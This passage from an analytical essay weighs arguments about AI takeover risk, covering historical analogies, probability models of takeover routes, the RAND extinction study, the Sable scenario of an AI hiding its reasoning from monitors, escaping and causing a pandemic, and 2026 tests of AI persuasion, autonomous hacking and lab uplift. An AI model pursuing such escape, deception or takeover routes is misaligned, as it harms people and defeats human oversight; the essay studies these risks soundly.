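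The other objection is that the Spaniards did not win alone. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, and one can fairly describe the war as a rebellion that he joined. This weakens the argument about AI in one respect, since 500 soldiers were nowhere near enough. But it also supports the argument, because it shows that a small group can acquire an army by taking sides in other people's quarrels and can end up ruling its former allies as well as its enemies.

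Kokotajlo chose expeditions that succeeded, but others failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and led about 300 men inland, and only four of them reached Mexico. So the conquests show that such takeovers are possible, but not how often they succeed. They are also poor evidence about intelligence, since no one supposes that Cortés was cleverer than the Aztecs in the way a superintelligence would be cleverer than us. His advantages were steel, horses, ships and years of experience in the Caribbean. A defender of the case for AI risk can use the conquests to argue that a lead in technology and experience brings power, but still has to show how an AI system would get such a lead while people owned its computers.

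### Chimpanzees

Comparing humans with chimpanzees seems to avoid that difficulty, because the difference here is one of intelligence. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same weight, but people decide which forests to leave standing, and therefore where chimpanzees can survive. Our brains are about three times the size of theirs and built on much the same plan. Defenders argue that if such a modest difference gives one species this much power over another, we should worry about machines that exceed us by as much.

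Grace's objection about culture applies here too. People with brains like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were rare and lived by hunting and gathering. The later change was in their accumulated knowledge and their numbers. On this view, a human left alone in the forest without tools or training would have no power over chimpanzees and might die within a week.

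That is right about a single human, but accumulating culture takes one or more mental abilities. Chimpanzees learn from one another and use simple tools, yet in millions of years they have never developed anything like farming or writing. Something about human minds made accumulation possible, and power followed after a very long delay. This supports a weaker version of the bridging premise, in which a difference in intelligence leads to power through knowledge, numbers and cooperation. AI systems might go through those stages far more quickly than our ancestors did, since they can already read our books and be copied in minutes.

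It is uncertain whether a further step in capability would bring as large a gain in power as the step from other apes to humans did. Grace notes that the important difference between humans and other apes may be one that helps with communication. If so, humans have already crossed that threshold, and machines that learn from our writing have in effect crossed it too. There may be further thresholds, but the comparison with chimpanzees gives no reason to expect one.

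The two situations also began differently. At least at first, people build AI systems and decide what tools they receive and whether they multiply, whereas chimpanzees did not build the first humans and had no say in these matters. People can also learn from what happened to the chimpanzees.

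## The demand for a concrete scenario

The Spanish conquests and the history of chimpanzees are evidence that one group can come to dominate another, but they don't show how an AI system would dominate people, which readers naturally want to know. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic warned that rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" It described two broad paths, in which people either use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. That answer is too general to satisfy anyone who suspects that the argument relies on magic, but defenders who give more detail are criticized for being too specific.

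### Too vague or too detailed

Every detail a defender adds to make a scenario less mysterious is another thing that could go differently. If he says only that a superintelligence would find some way to win, critics reply that he has left out the step that matters, like the scientist in Estep's cartoon. If he instead tells a story with a stolen password, a bribed technician and a secret computer centre, they reply that the company might have changed the password, the technician might have gone to the police, and someone might have noticed the electricity bill.

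Both complaints can be fair. Someone who gives no route has given no reason to think that one exists. Adding details to a story makes it less probable, although it often makes the story seem more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would break off. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, even though relations break off whenever both happen.

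The AI researcher Kaj Sotala sees the same difficulty in the usual story, in which one research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he agrees with critics that such stories have "lots of burdensome details".

Whether a concrete scenario is useful depends on what it is for. If a critic claims that an AI system could not possibly gain power, one story whose steps are all possible is enough to refute him, however unlikely the story is. If he asks how likely a takeover is, the story doesn't answer his question. Finding a flaw in it also reveals little about the likelihood, unless other stories have the same flaw. But a defender who drops each story when someone refutes it, and remains just as confident, is making the kind of claim that Brooks objected to.

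### Steps and routes

A disaster that requires every step in a story to happen can't be more probable than the least probable step, while a disaster that could happen by any of several routes is at least as probable as the most probable route. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls the first kind of model conjunctive and the second disjunctive.

Take a takeover that needs five steps, each with a probability of 0.8 if the earlier ones have succeeded. The probability of all five is:

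0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Now take five independent routes, each with a probability of only 0.1. The probability that all five fail is 0.9⁵, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Even if a critic is right that each of five scenarios is improbable, the chance that at least one of them happens can be higher than the chance of a single scenario in which every step is likely. Showing that each scenario is far-fetched is therefore not enough to dismiss the risk.

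But the routes may all need the same thing, such as a system far more capable than any that exists. If that shared premise has a probability of 0.5, and each route has a probability of 0.1 given that the premise is true, the total is:

0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.20

The table shows what happens to this total as the defender thinks of more routes.

| Probability of the shared premise | 1 route | 5 routes | 10 routes | 50 routes |
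|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Adding routes that depend on the same premise brings the total probability closer to the probability of that premise but can never raise it higher. If you think there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will build a system of the required kind, more takeover stories that assume such a system shouldn't persuade you that the danger exceeds 5 percent. Evidence about the premise could, and so could a single route that doesn't need it. If five routes that depend on the premise give a total of 0.02, adding one independent route with a probability of 0.1 raises the total to about 0.12, which is above the 0.05 limit for routes that need the premise.

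The figures also depend heavily on whether the steps of a plan, or the different routes, are independent of each other. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a system can complete all five steps of a plan, and otherwise it fails at every one. Each step then has a probability of 0.8, and so does the whole plan. Treating the steps as independent would give the plan a probability of only 0.33. Similarly, if five routes each have a 0.1 chance of success and would all succeed in exactly the same circumstances, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 0.1. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes a long plan look less likely to succeed than it is, and makes a long list of routes look more dangerous than it is.

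Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that all six of its premises must hold. The EA Forum entry contrasts it with an argument by Soares that any one of several conditions could lead to catastrophe. The entry adds that real disasters usually combine the two forms. For example, a disaster might require either both A and B, or C alone. Someone can therefore get a high or low estimate of the risk by choosing one form and ignoring the other.

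In his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander calls it a reasonable objection that superhuman AI, its spread through the economy and its victory over people's existing advantages might each never happen or take a very long time. But he thinks it is hard to choose the probabilities so that less than 5 to 10 percent remains for the full nightmare within ten years. That isn't obvious, because a chain of five steps, each with a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, leaves about 3 percent. His figure may still be right, but it needs an argument about the particular steps.

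### Routes that need less than superintelligence

Sotala's most useful idea is to weaken the shared premise. He writes that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have the abilities needed to take over the world, but that a system with *only* those abilities would be just as dangerous. He calls them crucial capabilities and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, without claiming that the list is complete. The level of skill a system would need in any of them depends on the defences it faces. Sotala thus replaces one question about general intelligence with several narrower ones that people can investigate separately.

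Sotala points out that an AI doesn't have to escape. Its owners might release it to make money or because they trust it, or they might put it in charge of a company. It could even gain power while officially confined to giving advice, if its advice had always been right and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he notes that such routes can combine, since an AI that had slowly gained a lot of power might later find a way to gain much more.

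A system also doesn't have to be sure of winning before it acts. If several AI systems were competing, one might make a bid for power despite poor odds because waiting would make them worse. Sotala therefore adds a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths but not enough to rule the world.

This makes the case less dependent on a single extraordinary machine. It also broadens the case to include disasters from which people recover, as well as a permanent loss of control. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* covers both. He gives no probabilities for his routes, and several of them still need a system that is extremely good at persuasion or strategy.

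Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, try to be specific without telling a story. They borrow the idea of failure modes from engineering, where analysts list the ways in which a system could break down and the barriers that should prevent it. They distinguish AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives, people who use AI to do harm, organizations that fail, and competitors who deploy systems too hastily. For a route that runs through a disaster, they then set out a sequence:

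1. An AI-related hazard arises.
2. It has serious effects in the world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People try to intervene and fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilization.
6. Attempts to preserve or restore what people need for a viable future fail too.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

The order can vary, and some routes involve no sudden disaster. People might hand over one important decision after another until they could no longer realistically take them back. Whatever the route, Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each transition "requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument". For example, a system's excellent score on a cognitive test doesn't show that an attempt to stop the system would fail. They also warn that closing one route may leave others open, and that routes can share a weakness.

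This is a good answer to the dilemma, because a critic can attack a particular transition and a defender can't make up for a missing one with colourful detail. But Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability. They define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, and concede that nobody has a common scale for measuring the two. Their framework organizes the questions but doesn't show whether the answers are cause for alarm.

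### From proteins to molecular machines

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario has attracted both complaints for almost twenty years. In a version published in 2008, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, designs new ones for particular jobs, and gets them made by people who don't know what the proteins are for. The proteins build very small machines, which build better ones, until the system has its own industry and no longer needs people. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he presented a similar story as a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least this well and would probably think of something better.

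The first step used to look like the weak point. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and critics doubted that even a superintelligence could calculate the shape without an impossibly large computer. In 2020, AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Yudkowsky remarked in the 2022 essay that the objection had become less common.

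He was justified in saying so, because the critics had treated a hard problem as impossible, and AlphaFold, a program far short of superintelligence, solved a large part of it. But AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory measurements, so it is a poor example of pure thought replacing experiment.

AlphaFold also left most of the scenario unsolved. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, whereas a designer has to find a sequence that will do a particular job. Researchers have become much better at this, and the biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, but they generally still have to make several candidates and test which ones work. A protein with the right shape may also do the wrong thing, or nothing. Even a protein that does one job well is still very far from the factory in the scenario.

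The later steps depend on chemistry, and the blogger titotal raised detailed objections to them in a 2023 essay, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name for the finished machines, which would be as small as bacteria but made of something like diamond. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who published theoretical designs for such machines in 1992. titotal, who works in computational physics, looked for evidence that anyone could build them and found a small field that consisted mostly of calculations. Experimenters had moved single silicon atoms with the tip of a microscope, in a near-perfect vacuum and usually in extreme cold, but nobody had built even a simple diamond structure this way. He concluded that the machines were not a near-term threat.

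The conditions matter because proteins are soft and work in water, while the proposed methods of placing carbon atoms need a vacuum so that nothing else can react with the unfinished surface. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how his story gets from one to the other. titotal has also argued that better simulations wouldn't remove the need for experiments. The equations that govern electrons are well known, but the work of solving them exactly grows so fast with the number of electrons that chemists have to use approximations, and they judge how good those are by comparing them with measurements.

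There are several replies. Living cells already contain molecular machines that copy themselves, so such machines are possible, as Soares points out with the example of ribosomes. The machines don't have to be made of diamond. Few people have ever worked on building things atom by atom, so their lack of success is weak evidence about what a much larger and smarter effort could do. Yudkowsky also offered the story only as an example.

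Cells show that self-copying machines are possible, but they are weak evidence that such machines could give their designer control of the world. Bacteria have copied themselves for billions of years, and other organisms eat them, starve them of food and fight off infection. A machine that gave its designer that much power would have to overcome such obstacles considerably better than bacteria do.

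Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the point about experiments, in material quoted by Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They expect a superintelligence to run advanced simulations, get everything it can out of existing data, design its technology with a margin for remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Good engineers do these things, so the answer doesn't rely on magic. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up the work enormously, but he thinks microscopic factories might still be difficult, especially for a system only moderately better than people. The scenario depends on how many experiments would remain, which nobody knows.

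How much titotal's objection reduces the total risk depends on where it applies. If it removes one of the five routes in the earlier example, the total falls only from 0.20 to 0.17. But if all five routes need a system that can replace most experiments with thought, and the objection lowers the probability of that shared premise from 0.5 to 0.25, the total falls to 0.10. A defender who answers titotal with "it would use some other technology" therefore has to say whether that technology needs fewer experiments.

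### RAND's attempt to describe human extinction

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organization best known for its work on nuclear strategy, started from the critics' position and tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and examined only whether it could.

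The team set a very demanding standard. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent. The team examined three routes to extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the full report's verdicts, which are more mixed than Vermeer's summary.

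| Route | What stands in the way | The team's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too widely spread, even for all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too | Couldn't decide whether extinction was likely, and couldn't rule it out |
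| Deliberate heating of the climate | Someone would have to make powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale and keep it secret | A true threat of extinction, but unclear what AI would contribute |

The team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be immensely hard but that it isn't absurd to say AI could do it. He also thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without intending to.

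Critics of vague arguments had asked for this kind of work, and the result is useful. The last requirement, for example, means that an AI that depended on human electricians would endanger itself by killing them. People can also watch for robots that can run a power station without help, since these would remove that obstacle.

But the study can't support a general conclusion that AI couldn't cause extinction. The hypothesis was about every possible scenario, so three poor ones wouldn't confirm it. A single good one would refute it, and the report calls the climate route a "potential falsification". The team also examined the routes mostly one at a time, although a passage quoted in The Sociable shows they recognized that a capable enemy might combine them.

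The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Its better objection is that people who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the population of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

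That distinction is right, and the case for AI risk is mainly about losing control. An AI that wanted control could keep the electricians alive and make them work, so it might not need the fourth item on RAND's list. But the bombs led to a surrender because a large German army was already in the country and the air force could bomb other cities too. The example shows how few people a conqueror with overwhelming force may need to kill, but not how an AI would get that force. The reply suggests that it might take money from banks, hire people and manipulate what they read, but concedes that all this is speculative. One reader commented that the reply could have done with a concrete example.

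### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a long scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Three chapters follow an AI called Sable, which its developers run for sixteen hours on all their computers to solve difficult mathematical problems. Sable learns to think in a way its monitors don't understand, and it arranges for its plans to survive in the version the company releases. Copies of Sable steal the program, run it in secret, and gather money and human helpers. Sable causes a pandemic, and people give it more and more computing power in the hope of a cure. Eventually it becomes superintelligent, builds robots or molecular machines, and no longer needs anyone. The book presents this as an example, not a forecast.

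In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends the book but dislikes its story, because each twist gives readers another chance to say that it sounds crazy. He objects most to the new technique that makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more chips. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares added it to produce a sudden jump from safe to dangerous, and that they should have argued for such a jump if they expect one. He prefers his own *AI 2027*, where companies gradually hand power to their AI systems because it pays. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares invented the hacking and the pandemic to satisfy critics from 2005, who were sure that nobody would be careless enough to give an AI control.

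The demand for a concrete scenario helped make this one less believable. A story in which people give the system what it needs has fewer remarkable events. It also changes the premise, relying less on an AI that could beat us and more on people who wouldn't stop it.

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also takes superintelligence seriously, but she thinks the story needs a fast takeoff, a rapid and sharp rise from below the human level to far above it. The book she is reviewing gives the idea only two sentences in its introduction. Recent progress, she writes, has been fast but fairly predictable, and AI has spent much longer between the village idiot and Einstein than Yudkowsky once expected. If progress stays continuous, she argues, people will have more than one chance to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a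 fast takeoff, but she thinks that at least his certainty does.

MacAskill made a similar criticism in a short review on Twitter. He thinks the book skips the most important period, when AI systems are around human level. During that period, people could use vast amounts of AI labour to make the next systems safe, and would learn what the first superintelligent ones might be like. He expects AI research to speed up a great deal, and his best guess is that once AI fully automates it, three to five years of progress would happen in one. But he thinks a gradual rise would still be valuable, and he doesn't dismiss the danger of a takeover.

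A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that critics had misread the story. In it, AI stops improving for a while at around the human level, and there is no runaway self-improvement before Sable escapes. Yudkowsky and Soares based Sable's sudden success at mathematics on the jump that OpenAI's o3 model had made on a test of reasoning. The colleague also argued that gradual progress wouldn't help much. A general who gets only one new soldier a day will still eventually have an army large enough for a coup, and his good behaviour before then is poor evidence of how he will behave afterwards.

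The comparison shows that something can grow smoothly and still cross a dangerous threshold. But each soldier directly adds to what the general can do by force, and the ruler can count them. An AI that gets slightly better at mathematics every day hasn't necessarily gained anything it could use against a government. So the comparison assumes that capability turns into power, which many of the critics doubt. It works better as a reply to MacAskill, who accepts that AI could become powerful enough but disputes how well people would use the time before it does.

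Kraus does raise that doubt. He writes that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that Sable's success against one obstacle after another is far from guaranteed. People could also make each obstacle harder for a real system to get past, for example by investigating when a model starts to think in ways nobody can read, protecting the program against theft, or having cheaper models check what it writes. Used like this, a scenario is useful even if it is very improbable, just as a fire drill is useful even though the fire will probably start in a different room.

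He also finds that the world around Sable has not adapted to AI this capable. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic. A world with systems that good would probably have had some alarming incidents already. It might also contain billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help stop Sable.

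In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those other agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave people out. They also say that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. On the first reply, who would win depends on whether people can control the goals of AI systems. If people can't, the other agents offer no protection, but if they can, even imperfectly, Sable faces much stronger opposition than in the story. Kraus thinks the second reply would need a book of its own to defend. He concludes that neither Yudkowsky's near-certainty nor the sceptics' confidence has enough support, but he doesn't conclude that the danger is small.

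## What AI systems have done in tests and in the world

To carry out its plans, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story has to break into computers, win people over, solve mathematical problems, do research and cause a disease. For years, people could only assert or deny that machines would learn to do these things, but by the end of 2026 researchers had tested real systems on a modest version of each. The results show which of these abilities have started to appear, and under what conditions. We can't infer from them what a superintelligence could do, because none of the systems tested was one.

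### Persuasion

Stories of AI takeover often depend on an AI that can talk people into things. An extreme claim is that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted instead that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI systems with skilled persuaders.

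The researchers recruited almost 7,000 people online. In the main experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether the partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people, relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

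| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans | Lead of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
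| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The most persuasive, a coached debater, was still 4 points behind the AI.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted the effect, whether or not the claims were true. Listeners could hardly tell when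 a partner was giving them false information.

A more capable system might choose its claims much better, which the experiment didn't test, but it couldn't make anyone read much faster. If the lead comes from volume, reading speed will soon limit how far it can grow.

In another experiment, participants received a bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

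Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants. Among those who rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the others.

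The experiments refute the view that trained people can at least match AI in a written conversation, but they don't support claims of near-total control. Only 48 percent of the people who at first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected pound is also very different from handing over a password or betraying an employer, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction remains largely untested. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas people outside a study can end the conversation or ask a friend for advice.

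A system that wanted human helpers wouldn't need to control everyone, however. Suppose that only one person in a thousand would agree to a dangerous request. If the system asked 5,000 people who decided independently, the probability that at least one agreed would be:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

We can learn little about such rare people from averages like those in the table. But the same arithmetic applies to people who would act against the system. If one person in a thousand would report the request to the police, it is just as likely that somebody would do so.

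### Breaking into computer networks

The claim that an AI could break into computers by itself used to be as speculative as the claim about persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, now tests it with simulated company networks. AISI gives a model an objective and access to a network, then leaves it to work alone. One simulation, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

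AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model, which also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower. But these networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI wrote in April that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

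AISI then spent five months on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority. Zero Energy has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs.

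| Simulated network | Results published | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None of 10 (16 of the 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
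| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It also lists the limits of the result. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. A setup mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any login details.

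The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a good security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that AISI regards the result as a minimum, because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before and can probably do more.

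Between April and December, AISI answered one of the two main objections to its tests, that the networks were barely protected. It has not answered the other, that nobody was actively defending them, because it has measured how well the models attack but not how quickly a security team would stop them. The tests also end when the model reaches its objective on the network, so they don't show what a system could do with a company's computers once it controlled them, or for how long.

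The results also show why it is risky for critics to infer from a model's failures that later models will fail. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra, one generation later. When a model has to get every step of a long attack right, steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden leap in the final result. With 32 steps, a 90 percent chance of completing each one gives about a 3 percent chance of completing them all, while a 99 percent chance gives about 72 percent.

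The evidence no longer comes only from simulations. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had reached real systems outside their tests that year. People have also used AI to attack real organizations. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a better-written email to an attack that the AI ran itself, so readers can't tell from the label alone how well a system would do without human attackers.

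### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the main exception to Kelly's objection that discoveries need experiments, so it is a good place to see what thinking alone can do. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described AI's contributions to research mathematics as an existence proof. But companies choose which successes to announce, so their announcements don't show how often AI fails. Epoch AI designed a test to measure that.

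Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems. Some are easy ones that nobody had bothered with, while others have occupied whole fields. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, chose 68 that he considered difficult and important, all of them unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

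GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All these efforts together cost over $220,000.

GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in six out of six attempts and another in four out of four, but it solved none of the remaining problems in a total of 172 attempts. This is weak evidence about Karnofsky's population of millions of copies. If one copy of a model can't solve a problem, several more copies often can't either, because they tend to get stuck in the same places. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI tried most of these problems no more than five times each, and because millions of copies could divide a problem among themselves instead of each starting afresh.

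A model may fail an attempt even after finding a proof that would convince a mathematician, because it could run out of money while translating the proof into Lean. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures in an 18-page proof, and the Lean version that followed ran to 1.2 million lines.

The figures were soon out of date. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. We can't compare this directly with the 2 solved in the original test, because Epoch AI's limits on money and time didn't apply to OpenAI. But it does show that a low score under a small budget can be a poor guide to what a company will achieve with its best model.

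Solutions like these count as research by ordinary standards, since Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper about the benchmark of the same name, points out that it can be hard to judge whether a solution contains new ideas or recombines known techniques. This uncertainty may not matter much for the argument about AI risk, because much human research recombines known techniques too. It matters more that a proof needs nobody's cooperation, whereas even a flawless plan to take over a power station can fail because an engineer pulls out a cable.

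### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In Yudkowsky's story about proteins, people do the laboratory work for the superintelligence, which is possible only if an AI can guide whoever does the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI could guide beginners.

In the summer of 2025, researchers brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the safety filters off. Participants received training only in safety and, before the groups were formed, in how to use AI. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of producing a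 virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out that AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. They calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. In a later analysis, they combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate disadvantage, no effect, and more than a doubling.

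AI seemed to help modestly. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group. But people who used AI more didn't do better than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

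The results were poor partly because the models often suggested the wrong materials or gave incorrect genetic sequences, and beginners couldn't recognize the mistakes. More capable models would presumably make fewer of them. Beginners also had trouble with skills that people learn by watching and practising, such as keeping samples sterile or seeing whether cells are healthy. Written advice may help less with those, even if it comes from a more capable model.

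The trial can't support a general claim that AI is harmless in biology. The models are now more than a year old. The participants were also beginners, and an expert would know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a secret project would have to obtain for itself.

### Research that no computer can mark

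Most tests of whether AI systems can do AI research use tasks that a computer can mark, as METR's time horizons do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried tasks that a computer cannot mark. They found two groups of researchers with unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the internet by itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and additional computing for experiments. One of the original researchers then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

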